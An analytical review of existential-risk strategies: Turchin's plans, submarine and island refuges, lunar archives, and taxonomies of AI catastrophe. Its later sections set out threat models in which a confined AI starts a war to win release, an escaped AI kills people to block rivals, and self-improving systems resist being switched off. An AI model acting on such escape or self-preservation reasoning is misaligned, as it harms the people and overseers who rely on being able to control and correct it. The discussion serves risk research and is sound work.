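Batin and Turchin had treated space settlement as Plan C in 2012. Soon after the 2015 contest, Turchin made it part of Plan A, as one of four ways to prevent a catastrophe. By 2017 he had moved it to Plan B, where it stayed. Plan B makes the most sense, because a colony on Mars would not stop a plague on Earth but might leave some survivors. Resilience also moved from Plan A to Plan B, presumably for the same reason, and Plan C became the plan for preserving records.

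Decentralised monitoring became a separate option during the contest, and it includes most of the ideas Turchin took from the public. The full chart lists "Anonymous" hacker groups among the monitors, and a reader in the 2015 thread had suggested "something like a better version of anonymous" to keep a central authority in check.

Readers also objected to the dates. One argued that AI in particular might arrive much sooner or later than Turchin supposed, which would affect everything else, and that false precision would make a bad impression. This reader proposed labels such as "immediate" and "distant" instead. Turchin called the point really important, but in the 2017 chart the low-tech stage still runs from 2025 to 2050 and the high-tech stage from 2050 to 2100. The simplified grid in the 2018 article numbers the stages and omits the years. A Lifeboat Foundation post announced a new version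 of the full chart to go with the article.

Turchin (2019), *Multilevel Strategy for Personal Immortality*, applies the same four-plan structure to the survival of a single person, with the fight against ageing as Plan A and cryonics as Plan B.

### What the percentages imply

Turchin puts the chance of success at 10 per cent for some version of Plan A, 1 per cent for Plan B and below 0.01 per cent for Plan C. Each figure is for that plan alone, and he assumes that a catastrophe is certain if nobody acts.

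Plan A fails 90 per cent of the time and Plan B 99 per cent, so if their outcomes are independent, both fail 89.1 per cent of the time. Together they give humanity a 10.9 per cent chance of survival, of which Plan B contributes 0.9 points. Plan C would add less than a hundredth of a point, but it doesn't belong in the sum because it succeeds only after everyone has died. At best, some later civilisation would revive a few people.

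Like the lines of defence in the 2012 book, however, the plans are unlikely to be independent. On Turchin's figures, the total would be 10 per cent if Plan B could work only where Plan A had already worked, and 11 per cent if it worked only where Plan A had failed, so the overlap between the plans changes the total by at most one percentage point.

How the versions of Plan A combine matters much more. After the 2015 contest he gave international control, decentralised monitoring and Friendly AI a 10 per cent chance each. If those chances were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 27 per cent, yet in 2018 he gave Plan A as a whole only 10 per cent. He may have become more pessimistic, but the lower figure also fits his view that the versions exclude one another in the end, since only one power can control the Earth. In the earlier text he also hoped that the best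 plan would cut the risk of catastrophe by 2100 from about 50 per cent to about 5 per cent. A plan would need a 90 per cent chance of success to do that, and he had given none of them more than 10 per cent.

Assuming that a catastrophe is otherwise certain also hides a plan's side effects, because no plan, however reckless, can make things worse if everyone is going to die anyway. If the starting risk is lower, a plan can cause a catastrophe in a world that would otherwise have escaped one. The last column below shows how high the chance of this could be before Plan A left people no safer than having no plan.

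| Risk with no plan | Risk with a harmless Plan A | Side risk at which Plan A stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 50% | 45% | 9% |
| 20% | 18% | 2.4% |

A reader who puts the danger at 20 per cent should therefore be far more suspicious of plans for a world government or an AI takeover than one who thinks the danger is certain. Turchin does count "collateral" risk as a drawback of a plan, along with the chance that it will block another plan, as a ban on technology would block space settlement, but he doesn't put a number on either.

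Turchin proposes to judge plans by how much they reduce the risk per dollar, and Plan B may do better by this measure. It adds 0.9 points where Plan A adds 10, so it is more cost-effective if it costs less than 9 per cent as much. If a super-UN cost 100 billion dollars and a set of refuges cost one billion, Plan A would cost 10 billion dollars per point and Plan B about 1.1 billion. These prices are made up, but a few refuges would surely be cheaper than a world government. Turchin says that Plan B could be more cost-effective in some situations, which seems to conflict with his statement elsewhere in the article that the order of the plans is also their order of expected usefulness.

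In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg offer a clearer way to think about such layers. They multiply three probabilities: that a catastrophe begins, that it then becomes global, and that it then kills everyone. If these are 20, 50 and 10 per cent, the risk of extinction is 1 per cent. Taking five percentage points off the first reduces the risk to 0.75 per cent, while taking five off the last reduces it to 0.5 per cent. They therefore advise people to ask which probability they can halve the most times, and to ignore the absolute size of a change. By this test, Turchin's plans do little, because Plan A cuts the chance of failure only from 100 to 90 per cent and Plan B only from 100 to 99, both far less than one halving.

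Their middle layer, response, has no letter of its own in Turchin's scheme, though it could well matter more than any bunker for a disease that starts in one city. He says only that limiting the size or speed of a catastrophe is an imperfect but possibly helpful step. In 2015 a reader suggested two boxes for this, one for measures such as stockpiling vaccines and one for detecting threats earlier. Turchin liked them, and the 2017 chart includes both ideas under A3.

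Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also qualify the rule about preparing everything at once. Spreading a large budget over all the layers makes sense because the cheapest improvements in any one layer soon run out, but it may be best to spend a small budget on a single layer. However, they leave out how one layer can help or harm another, which is the problem Turchin's climate example raises.

### Invented numbers, missing priorities and nobody in charge

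Turchin offers these numbers, like the percentages on his chart of dangers, only as his own estimates, so an obvious objection is that he made them up. *Extinction of the human species*, a more recent review, gives experts' judgements of likelihood where available. But those judgements are about dangers, and it is even harder to estimate whether an institution that doesn't exist would prevent one. *Democratising Risk* goes further, criticising the use of expected values under this much uncertainty and contrasting it with best practice in disaster research and climate science.

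In 2015, a reader suggested using prediction markets in place of personal guesses. Since nobody could collect a bet on extinction, people would bet on severe disasters that leave survivors, and researchers would use the prices to estimate the risk of extinction. Turchin disliked the idea because he thought most people had strange beliefs about extinction and would dominate the market. Another reader doubted that enough serious people would bet on a nuclear war happening in a given year. Even a good market would only have estimated how likely the dangers were, and Turchin needed to compare ways of preventing extinction.

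The calculations are still useful for checking whether his views are consistent. On his figures, the overlap between A and B hardly matters, but side effects matter a great deal. Readers can repeat the calculations with different figures.

Another complaint was that the chart gave too little idea of what to do first. The reader who proposed the markets also said that people can't prepare for every catastrophe and should start with the most likely ones. Turchin gave him a prize for this. He thought that people could build refuges against disease and nuclear war but not against AI or nanotechnology, and that disease was now the more pressing of the two. Someone else asked why the chart listed planetary mining as a way to prevent extinction. Turchin said he had added it for people who think running out of resources is the main risk, and that he didn't believe in it himself without nanotechnology.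 Because the chart is meant to be exhaustive, it can include ideas that Turchin considers useless, and readers can't tell which ones they are. The 2018 article is better in this respect because it includes his preferred combination.

In his conclusion, Turchin concedes the most serious objection: "The suggested plan has no agent." The plan describes what humanity could do if it acted as one, which it doesn't. He expects different people and states to each choose one plan and commit fully to it, together covering much of the chart. This may work in the early stages, when a group that stockpiles food doesn't get in the way of one that studies AI alignment. It won't settle who controls the system at the end of Plan A, and Turchin thinks competition for that position could itself start a world war. He says there is no simple answer and hopes for peaceful integration. The backup plans better suited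 an author without government backing, since he could at least work out in detail how a submarine might keep some people alive.

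## Submarines, islands and records on the Moon

Between 2017 and 2019 Turchin published papers on three of his backup plans. He wrote the ones on submarines and islands, both part of Plan B (surviving a catastrophe), with Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University in California. He worked on Plan C, leaving records of humanity, with David Denkenberger, an engineer and co-author of *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*, a book about finding food when harvests fail worldwide.

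### When a refuge would matter

Beckstead's *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015) had already made the main case against refuges. A refuge helps only if a global catastrophe happens, the people inside live through it, and they then help civilisation recover in a way nobody outside could. Most disasters fail one of the last two conditions, either because they are "overkill" and would destroy the refuge too, or because they are "underkill" and would leave so many people alive outside that the refuge hardly matters. According to a 1979 American government report, tens of millions of people in each country would be expected to survive the first month of even an all-out nuclear war.

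Beckstead found only two disasters in which people in a refuge might be the only ones left, and he doubted both. One was a disease engineered to kill everybody, but an attacker would have to make a special effort to infect the more than one hundred peoples who remain largely uncontacted. The other was a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon that would spread long-lasting radioactivity. As far as the public record shows, nobody has built one. Refuges of a kind also exist already. Swiss bunkers have room for the country's whole population and hold four and a half months of food, and nuclear submarines can stay underwater for more than ninety days.

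He thought a refuge was more promising as a base for organising. Scattered survivors of a collapse might have enough food and skills between them but no way to bring these together, and a prepared group could do that. Even so, he guessed that money would achieve more if spent on preventing pandemics and nuclear war, or on ways of producing food quickly in a crisis.

Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, were more hopeful. Their standard for a good refuge is "surface-independence", meaning that the people inside need nothing from the Earth's surface. Such a refuge could be underground, under water or in space, where its occupants would be safe from the disaster and from desperate outsiders. Surface-independence is hard to achieve because the occupants would have to store or make all their food. Underground, they would also have to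 get rid of the heat that they and their machines produce. Submarines don't have this problem because cold water surrounds them.

### Old submarines, painted yellow

*Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017), by Turchin and Green, starts with existing naval submarines as possible refuges. A nuclear submarine makes its own power, oxygen and fresh water, withstands nearby explosions, and can move away from danger. Turchin and Green prefer the American Ohio class, which has a crew of 155 and which they expected the navy to start retiring in 2029. The paper describes eight stages and estimates costs from zero to 200 billion dollars, though Turchin later gave the range as one million to 100 billion dollars and the preparation time as 5 to 30 years.

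| Stage | People | Time without the surface | Cost in dollars | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military submarines as they are | about 1,000 | 3–4 months | nothing | now |
| The same, with survival as an extra mission | about 1,000 | 4 months | 1–100 million | 2020 |
| One old submarine, rebuilt | 100–300 | 6 months | about 1 billion | 2025 |
| One purpose-built submarine | 200–500 | 2 years or more | 2 billion | 2030 |
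| One giant "ark" | 2,000–5,000 | 10–100 years | 20 billion | 2040 |
| Ten purpose-built submarines | 2,000–5,000 | 2 years or more | 100 billion | 2040 |
| The ten, each with a port island | 2,000–5,000 | 50 years | 200 billion | 2040–2050 |
| Future submarines with robots | frozen embryos | hundreds of years | no estimate | after 2050 |

These are rough guesses, and elsewhere in the paper the ark costs up to 100 billion. The free stage offers little, because nearly everyone on patrol is a man. In the next stage, which is inexpensive, navies would make half of each crew women, add seeds, books and several tons of tools, and tell the crews what to do if the world ended. If most navies took part, this would create 20 to 60 refuges.

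Engineers could replace a retired submarine's weapons with supplies for a billion dollars or less. Turchin and Green suggest painting it yellow, after the Beatles song, and sailing it under the United Nations flag with a crew from rival powers. They also suggest paying for it by selling tickets or filming a reality show on board. A 200-billion-dollar version would have ten submarines, each with an uninhabited island that has docks, stores and fertile soil. A submarine's strong hull helps people survive the initial catastrophe, but they need land if contamination then lasts for decades.

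An Ohio-class submarine carries 24 missiles of 59 tons each. If supplies of the same weight replaced them, the crew could last 1,827 days, or five years, at 5 kilograms per person per day. Food is less dense than missiles, so the space would probably hold less. Corrosion and barnacles also damage the hull, parts break, and the chemicals that remove carbon dioxide from the air run out. The longest known stay under water is about three months. Turchin and Green think a submarine could last at most about five years without a dock.

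They argue that Beckstead underestimates engineered disease and radioactive contamination, which new technology could make much more likely within twenty years. They also think submarines could help after a medium-sized asteroid impact, a huge volcanic eruption, or a brief period of extreme heat. But they accept that most survivors would usually be on land.

Turchin and Green also use asteroids to answer the point about overkill. Bodies 10 kilometres across hit the Earth about 30 times less often than those of 1 kilometre, and 100-kilometre bodies are 30 times rarer again. If submarines make a difference only at 10 kilometres, they are unnecessary in 97 per cent of impacts, useful in 3 per cent and useless in 0.1 per cent. Submarines would therefore help in nearly all the impacts that could kill everyone on land. This argument depends on larger asteroids being much rarer, and Turchin and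 Green admit that some other dangers don't follow the pattern. For example, somebody who designs a disease to kill everyone is aiming for the extreme case.

Their examples also include gamma-ray bursts, violent explosions in space, because a submarine could move to the sheltered side of the Earth. The gamma rays usually last only seconds or minutes, so the crew would need a warning. *Gamma Ray Bursts Effects on Extinction and Survivability in the Galaxy* (2026) also makes the danger look smaller, as it estimates that bursts of the kind it studied could have devastated humanity's ancestors during at most 200 million of the last 540 million years.

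The weakest assumption in the submarine plan is that the land will be fit to live on before the submarine wears out. Radioactive cobalt takes 5.26 years to lose half its radioactivity, so a crew that landed after five years would face just over half the original radiation. The sea would dilute the cobalt and protect the crew while they stayed on board, but Turchin and Green say the project makes sense only if some habitable land remains. The plan would work much better against a disease that died out with its victims.

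The crew would then have to repopulate the Earth. Turchin and Green think 155 people could be enough, since groups of around 70 seem to have settled Polynesia and the Americas, and frozen sperm and eggs would reduce inbreeding. In the best case, they expect the crew to have a million descendants after nearly three hundred years. That would require the population to double about every 24 years, without modern hospitals for most of that time.

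They put the chance that submarines would save humanity in a suitable catastrophe at 1 to 10 per cent. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a study of settlements in space, turns such a figure into a benefit by multiplying the chance that everyone on Earth dies by the chance that the settlement carries on afterwards. If there is a 2 per cent chance of a disaster that kills everyone on land, submarines that work 10 per cent of the time reduce the risk of extinction by 0.2 percentage points, and submarines that work 1 per cent of the time reduce it by 0.02 points. That might be good value for 100 million dollars but looks much worse for 200 billion.

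A settlement or submarine is no help if it is still unfinished when the disaster happens. Turchin and Green recommend the early stages and advise against the later ones, which new dangers could make obsolete before they are finished.

### Fifteen islands

Islands are less well protected than submarines, but people can live on them for centuries. In 1918, being on an island protected people from the Spanish flu only if they closed their ports in time. New Caledonia and American Samoa kept the flu out by quarantine and had no deaths. Neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people.

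In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2019), Turchin and Green describe the ideal refuge as an island thousands of kilometres from any large settlement and away from shipping routes. It has no airport, because aircraft spread infections. It has 100 to 1,000 inhabitants, fertile soil, fresh water, its own energy and a harbour for large ships. An ice-free mountain a kilometre high would protect people from tsunamis. The island should also be defensible and free of active volcanoes, and its laws should allow building. Of the world's about one million islands, they name only 15 candidates, including these six.

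| Island | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Kerguelen (France) | Very remote, with sheep, harbours and no airport | 45 residents and no large trees |
| Devon Island (Canada) | A base where people practise living on Mars | Seasonal, and unable to feed itself |
| North Sentinel (India) | A people who live without the outside world | They try to kill anyone who approaches |
| Pitcairn (Britain) | Inhabited for 200 years, with no airport | Small; an earlier population died out |
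| Guam (United States) | Few birds that could bring flu, and a military base | Earthquakes, tsunamis and 160,000 people |
| New Zealand | Industry, food and an educated population | Volcanoes and many airports |

The other candidates are Spitsbergen, Ellesmere, Simushir, South Georgia, St Helena, Easter Island, Wrangel, the Caribbean islands and Japan. No candidate meets every criterion. Turchin and Green hope that different islands would survive different disasters. Kerguelen and Devon Island, for instance, are on opposite sides of the Earth, so a disaster centred near one might spare the other.

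Turchin and Green think Kerguelen, in the southern Indian Ocean, is among the best places for a long stay. It is 3,000 kilometres from Réunion, and a return trip by ship takes 28 days. Strong winds would delay ash and fallout from the north. But its 45 residents live at a scientific station, and Turchin and Green put the minimum for a lasting population at about 100. Their weakest assumption is that such a community could support itself once the supply ships stopped. If it did, its descendants might still be trapped, because they would have no timber to build ships. Turchin and Green suggest planting trees and storing seeds there in advance.

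Turchin and Green expect that after a collapse, people on the continents would live by looting, because it is easier than making things, and would forget how their machines worked. A large island country such as New Zealand could keep its schools and roughly mid-twentieth-century technology, then help rebuild the rest of the world over several centuries.

They give no price for an island refuge. Existing communities offer some protection at no cost. Adding seeds, books and data would be fairly cheap, but a purpose-built shelter could be very expensive. Turchin has estimated that islands would help in probably less than 1 per cent of possible catastrophes.

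Recent research favours the large islands. In *No Place to Hide?*, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 152 documents on nuclear war, asteroids, volcanoes, pandemics and several ways electricity and other infrastructure could fail worldwide. They found no place that could resist everything, but Australia, which is missing from Turchin and Green's list, did best across the widest range. Small islands are often exposed to tsunamis and rising seas, and their economies are too small to make fuel or medicine. However, Jehn and colleagues were asking where a society could keep working, and a small island that can feed itself may still be useful if the aim is only to keep the species alive.

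*Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* adds a reason to favour islands in the Southern Hemisphere. It cites climate models in which island nations there suffer less from a nuclear winter, when smoke from burning cities blocks the sun. It also cites an ice-core study that placed about 60 per cent of large past eruptions in the Northern Hemisphere.

### Feeding everyone else

Beckstead prefers food over shelters because most people might survive the first weeks after a nuclear war or a huge eruption, then starve when crops couldn't grow. A submarine would feed 155 of them, while a method of making food without much sunlight could feed millions and help keep hospitals, power stations and governments running.

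Denkenberger has spent much of his career on ways to feed people after a catastrophe, partly through the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a research organisation. Jehn and colleagues describe several of these methods. Seaweed, especially from the Pacific, could supply a significant share of the world's calories. Fungi grow on wood, and factories could raise edible microbes on methane. Paper mills and breweries could switch to making food. These methods need engineers to prepare designs beforehand and a government that can convert factories quickly. They would not help people dying of an engineered disease, so refuges keep some advantage there.

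### A message on the Moon

In *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity's Data on the Moon* (2018), Turchin and Denkenberger propose leaving records for another intelligent species, which they think might evolve on Earth in about 100 million years. They think complex life has roughly 600 million years left.

Erosion and the movement of the continents would destroy most objects on the Earth's surface in that time. The Moon has no weather or moving plates, and tiny meteorites wear away only 2 to 4 centimetres of its surface in 100 million years. But a one-kilogram meteorite hits any given ten-metre square about once in 25 million years, so the message would have to be buried at least a metre or two deep.

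Turchin and Denkenberger want to send at least 100 gigabytes. The text of the English Wikipedia takes up about 10 gigabytes, and one human genome takes up less than one. A commercial disk that holds 100 gigabytes weighs 20 grams, but its makers promise only a thousand years, and reading it requires a Blu-ray drive. Engraved metal disks last longer, and anyone with a microscope can see the text, but they hold less. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) raises a similar problem with stores of knowledge for human survivors, who may not know a store exists or may have to work out what it means. Another species would not know a human language, so Turchin and Denkenberger would begin with pictures and films.

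DNA and frozen tissue need extreme cold to last. At the temperature of liquid nitrogen, chemical reactions are so slow that 100 million years do less damage than a few minutes at body temperature. Some craters near the Moon's poles never get sunlight and are even colder. But cold doesn't stop radioactivity, and tissue contains a little radioactive potassium that would keep breaking up the DNA from inside.

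The finders also have to know where to look. Turchin and Denkenberger propose crashing spacecraft into the Moon to draw an obviously artificial figure with the message at its centre. For astronomers on Earth to see the figure through a one-metre telescope, each crater would have to be about 500 metres wide, which would take a nuclear weapon or a projectile of many thousand tons. A one-ton spacecraft makes a crater of 5 to 10 metres, which the finders would probably notice only once they had spaceflight. Even a larger crater can be hard to find. The Apollo programme deliberately crashed rocket stages into the Moon, and researchers did not find one of the craters, about 40 metres wide, until 2016.

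Turchin and Denkenberger divide the message between two sites, because the best place for a visible sign is near the equator on the side facing the Earth, and the best place for tissue is at a pole. The equatorial part would contain directions and an urgent warning about whatever killed humanity. A recorder would save about 100 kilobytes of news a day and bury the disk if transmissions from Earth stopped. The polar part would hold the DNA and most of the data.

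Sending a payload of up to a kilogram on a mission already going to the Moon would cost about a million dollars, and a special lander would cost about a billion. Turchin and Denkenberger say a single cheap message would have a "minuscule" chance of success because it would most likely get lost.

Bringing people back would take far more than a list of genes. The finders would need to know how human cells work, since the machinery that reads DNA might have changed in 100 million years. They would need genes from hundreds of people to avoid inbreeding, and recordings of family life to show them how to raise a child. Turchin and Denkenberger think it would be wrong to recreate humans without human culture. The finders would probably need advanced AI to recreate people properly.

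The finders would also have to want to revive humanity. Turchin and Denkenberger describe an exchange in which humanity gives a warning that may save the finders, and the finders revive humanity in return. Nothing would enforce this exchange, so the finders could keep the data and do nothing. They may well fear the message, as people would have reason to in Turchin's story about hostile computer code from space. They may also have moral doubts about reviving humans. Scientists have recovered most of the Neanderthal genome, and the usual view is that reviving Neanderthals would be unethical.

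The plan's weakest assumption is that a species with telescopes will evolve again. Such a species is known to have evolved only once in more than half a billion years of animal life. Turchin and Denkenberger concede that if another civilisation did arise, adding humans to it would be worth much less than the civilisation itself. The warning might therefore do more good than the DNA.

*A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (2022) proposes a lunar archive for human survivors instead. Its lead author, Carson Ezell, said in *The moon is the perfect spot for humanity's offsite backup* (2022) that Covid-19 had shown how vulnerable an interconnected world is. Turchin and Denkenberger had called an earlier plan of this kind weak, because survivors who still had working radios to receive the data could have stored it on Earth as well.

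Several groups have tried to send records to the Moon, though none of their missions drew a beacon. The Arch Mission Foundation, whose disk flew on the first Falcon Heavy, put 30 million pages on an Israeli lander that crashed on the Moon in 2019. It then prepared 60 million pages for an Astrobotic lander that failed to reach the Moon in January 2024. Astronomy's *How the Moon can save Earth* reports that a data storage unit from another project arrived the next month on a lander that ended up on its side.

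### Whether any of this helps against AI

In the submarine paper, Turchin and Green say that no submarine refuge could protect people from a malicious superintelligence, but that one could help against a less capable AI. If a computer virus turned the world's drones, cars and household robots against people, a crew could wait in the deep ocean until the machines ran out of power. Because of the risk from such a virus, Turchin and Green would limit a refuge's connection to the internet.

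Turchin and Green are slightly more hopeful in the islands paper. They suggest that a hostile AI might leave small groups in remote places alone as long as they posed no threat, because hunting them down would take too many resources, though its calculation could change over time. The argument works only for an AI that has to conserve resources and has no use for the islands. The pi-computing machine in *Futurology* would eventually take Kerguelen for its materials, whether or not anyone lived there.

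*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives this hope some support. It distinguishes extinction from the collapse of civilisation, and points out that an AI process that wrecked the world's institutions would need some further means of killing the survivors. People on scattered islands would be among the hardest to reach. But the paper also accepts that extinction could happen without a separate collapse first, and a superintelligence that intended to kill everyone would presumably plan for the islands too.

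Distance offers even less protection in space. Turchin notes that a dangerous AI can travel along communication lines, so it could reach a Mars colony that stayed in touch with Earth. Turchin and Denkenberger reason that if a new civilisation appears on Earth, humanity probably died in some simpler way, before it could build powerful AI. A superintelligence that had killed humanity might still be running the planet, in which case no new species would get the chance to find the disks on the Moon.

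Turchin and Green nevertheless think that even a one per cent better chance of survival is worthwhile, especially while nobody has a workable answer to dangers as large as unsafe AI. That is a fair reason to prepare for plagues and wars, but their own judgement about submarines suggests that the improvement would be close to zero against a superintelligence that wants people dead. They also say that Friendly AI and international cooperation would do more good than refuges.

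## Classifying AI catastrophes in English-language journals, 2015 to 2020

How much a refuge would help against AI depends on the kind of catastrophe. On 10 July 2015, less than a month after his Moscow talk on AI scenarios, Turchin posted on LessWrong a map of the ways AI could fail. That November, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist in Kentucky, published a much simpler scheme that sorts dangerous AI systems by how and when they become dangerous. Turchin and Denkenberger later turned the LessWrong map into a journal article that classifies catastrophes mainly by how powerful the AI has become.

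### Yampolskiy's eight pathways

Yampolskiy was born in Riga in 1979 and has spent his career mostly in the United States. He took a combined bachelor's and master's degree at the Rochester Institute of Technology, then a doctorate at the University at Buffalo on detecting intruders in computer systems by their behavior. He joined the University of Louisville in 2008 and founded its cyber security laboratory. His university page, *Roman V. Yampolskiy, Ph.D*, also lists a visiting fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a role as its research adviser. His connection with the Moscow group was Turchin, who commented on a draft of his paper and wrote two of the earlier surveys it cites. Yampolskiy never belonged to the group himself.

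*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts dangerous systems into eight pathways, according to whether they became dangerous before or after deployment and whether the cause was deliberate action, a mistake, the environment, or the system's changes to itself. Yampolskiy considers the film plot in which a robot becomes self-aware and rebels to be probably the least likely way for a dangerous AI to appear.

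| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A state builds an AI weapon, or a programmer sabotages a safe system | A hacker reverses the goal of a system meant to cure cancer |
| By mistake | Designers choose goals that leave out human safety | A user gives a badly thought-out order and the system carries it out |
| From the environment | Astronomers pick up a complete AI in a radio signal | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that keeps a system friendly |
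| From the system itself | A self-improving system develops goals of its own | A superhuman system decides that its built-in friendliness is a bias and removes it |

The cancer example shows that a small change can cause a catastrophe. A medical AI gets a point for every case of cancer it prevents and loses one for every case it causes. If a hacker swaps the plus and minus signs, the system uses its medical knowledge to cause cancer instead, and a more capable system does more harm. The radio signal is the danger Turchin had described for the Lifeboat Foundation, and it appears here as one cell of a table.

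Among the less obvious mistakes before deployment, Yampolskiy includes copying an unvetted person's mind into a computer, because the copy would combine ordinary human greed and envy with far more power. He also includes failing to build a system that its makers can correct, which would make every other mistake permanent. After deployment, a machine might mishear "recognize speech" as "wreck a nice beach", or an artificial lawyer might find a dangerous loophole in the law.

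Yampolskiy admits that the boundaries are loose. Most of the problems could go in several cells, and he put each one where he thought it most likely to arise. The columns divide the first three rows by deployment, but deployment means little for a system that keeps rewriting itself, so he divides the fourth row by whether the system has become superhuman yet. Whether a system counts as malevolent can also depend on who is judging. He imagines one AI that the Islamic State builds to enforce sharia and another that Western countries build to enforce liberal democracy. Each side regards the other's AI as evil, even though both systems work as intended.

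### Malice before mistakes

Yampolskiy ranked deliberate malice first among the problems of AI safety. Someone who sets out to build a dangerous AI can include every flaw that other people would make by accident. Sceptics who say good engineers will avoid accidental faults can't say this about a system whose makers want it to be dangerous. He thought little would stop such systems once AI was widespread, at least until countries made creating them a crime. Even then, somebody would have to decide how to distinguish a malevolent AI from a more effective weapon. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), his timeline of AI failures, repeats the ranking.

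His point about flaws shows that a deliberately harmful AI could be as bad as any other. How much such an AI adds to the danger also depends on how many people want to build one and can. Hardly anyone wants to kill everybody, and armies want weapons that obey them. As long as only a few rich laboratories can build the most capable systems, a mistake in one of them seems a likelier cause of disaster than malice. Malice matters more as powerful systems become cheaper, because the few people who do want a catastrophe can then get such a system.

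### From narrow AI to an AI that rules

In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (*AI & Society*, 2018), Turchin and Denkenberger counted only disasters that would kill everyone or end civilisation. They complained that public debate had settled on two cases, robots that take people's jobs and the "paperclip maximiser", a superintelligence that turns everything into paperclips because it was given that goal. They wanted to cover the cases in between.

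Their table has a row for each stage of AI's power and a column for each kind of agent that might be responsible. The rows show roughly how much time people have to prepare, and the columns show whom to watch or restrain. Separate columns cover people who make errors, people who want to do harm, and people who accept a small chance of disaster for their own profit, such as the owner of an AI company who puts earnings before safety. Other columns cover the AI's own bugs, AIs with the wrong goals, many agents whose rivalry harms everyone, systems that aren't agents, and catastrophes that happen because nobody built an AI able to prevent them.

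| Stage | What the AI is like | Some of the catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | Excellent at one kind of task, unable to improve itself | A computer virus turns cars, aircraft and home robots against people; a fault in a nuclear command system starts a war; AI-made entertainment is so addictive that people stop having children |
| Young AI | Slightly above human level, improving itself, in danger of being switched off | A confined AI starts a war so that its owners will release it; an escaped AI kills people to stop them from building rivals |
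| Mature AI | In control of the Earth | It makes paperclips out of everything; it builds a shell around the Sun and leaves the Earth in the dark; it locks people up so that they can't hurt themselves |
| Mature AI that fails | Still in control, until a fault or a philosophical problem stops it | Power, medicine and defences stop together; its robots carry on without supervision |

The full table has eight rows and ten columns, but only about a third of the cells contain an example. The blanks are as hard to interpret as those in Turchin's earlier charts, and the selection of examples is uneven. Turchin and Denkenberger say at the start that they will leave out technological unemployment, then give it a cell. Their reasoning seems to be that people who feel useless might turn to addictive drugs designed by AI, and that the population would shrink over a century or so.

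Turchin and Denkenberger spend the most effort on the narrow AI stage. A virus with some AI could adapt itself to many types of machine and trick people into installing it. It might read someone's mail, then write a message in the same style with a "new version of my article" attached. Another program might hold people's files to ransom and use the money to pay programmers to improve it. They omit some targets to avoid giving terrorists ideas. They accept that a virus that attacked only one kind of system wouldn't cause extinction, and are more worried about many viruses at once, or a single one that could get into almost every computer.

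### The dangerous middle

Turchin and Denkenberger think the danger from AI peaks after the first self-improving AI appears and before one AI, or a group of them, controls the world, rather than growing steadily with the AI's power. The owners of an AI at this stage could switch it off, and rivals may soon build a stronger one, so the intermediate goals that Omohundro described would dominate its behaviour. Turchin and Denkenberger therefore expect a paperclip maximiser and a truly benevolent AI to behave almost identically during this period.

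They support the idea of a race with a small calculation. Suppose about a hundred teams are trying to build a general AI and all succeed within two years of one another. If the successes are evenly spread, one comes roughly every seven days. A young AI with a week before its first rival appeared couldn't design an elegant way of taking over, so it would have to use crude methods, such as provoking a nuclear war or releasing a simple biological weapon. A more advanced AI with its own nanotechnology could probably take over the world without killing anyone. On this view, a weaker AI may be more likely to kill people than a stronger one because it has fewer ways of achieving its goals.

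The estimated gap of a week depends on guesses about the teams. Turchin and Denkenberger also say there are only around ten main players. If only those ten matter, the same calculation gives a gap of 73 days, and a leader with a long head start could have much more time.

The claim that good and bad AIs would act alike is weaker still. An AI that values people's lives counts every death as a loss, while for a paperclip maximiser deaths only remove obstacles. Turchin and Denkenberger allow that a benevolent AI might choose a gentler route if this didn't endanger its success. They also argue that an AI that works with its owners has an advantage because it needn't spend effort on hiding and fighting. An AI that its makers had good reason to trust would therefore be under much less pressure to act drastically. The claim that good and bad AIs would behave similarly applies best to an AI already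 in conflict with its makers.

If several AIs develop at the same time, they may fight. Caring about people could then become a weakness, because an indifferent AI could threaten to release a deadly virus unless a friendly one gave way. Two friendly AIs might also fight if one cared only about humans and the other about every living thing, or if one insisted on leaving people free to choose while the other wanted to make them happy by force. People might not survive such a war, even if they could live under either AI alone.

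### An AI that stops

The last and most unusual group of scenarios begins after an AI has run the world well for a long time, and people depend on it for food, medicine and protection from other AIs. If it stops, people lose all three. It might stop because of a bug, a copy that prevents the original from deleting it, or a rebellion among robots too far away in space to control. Turchin and Denkenberger cite Eurisko, an early program that could modify its own rules and had problems when one rule came to exploit its internal scoring system.

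The AI might also stop acting because of its own reasoning. It could conclude that no fact about the world proves that any goal is worth pursuing, a problem the philosopher David Hume raised in 1739. It could calculate that in an infinite universe the total amount of good stays the same whatever it does. Turchin and Denkenberger call such ideas "philosophical landmines", a term from an earlier LessWrong post. People have had these thoughts for centuries and kept pursuing their goals. A machine that could rewrite its goals might take them more seriously, but one that simply had a goal would not need proof that the goal was justified.

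Turchin and Denkenberger also cite Alan Turing's halting problem to claim that nobody can predict whether or when an AI will halt, which overstates Turing's result. He proved that no single method can settle the question for every possible program. The answer is easy to prove for many particular programs, and engineers who wanted a system that kept running could choose a design they could check. Bugs and broken hardware are better reasons for concern. Turchin and Denkenberger consider a late halt improbable, but it belongs in the classification because hardly anyone planning for a benevolent AI had asked what would happen if it broke down.

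### One pathogen in two schemes

If a man with a grudge against humanity used a narrow AI, released for medical research, to design a dangerous germ, Yampolskiy's scheme would put this among the dangers that someone causes on purpose after deployment. In Turchin and Denkenberger's table, it would go in the first row, under people who want to do harm, where their own example is AI in dangerous biotechnology. It could equally go under systems that aren't agents, since the AI is only a tool with no aim of its own. The table has an entry there too, for AI that speeds up work on other weapons of mass destruction.

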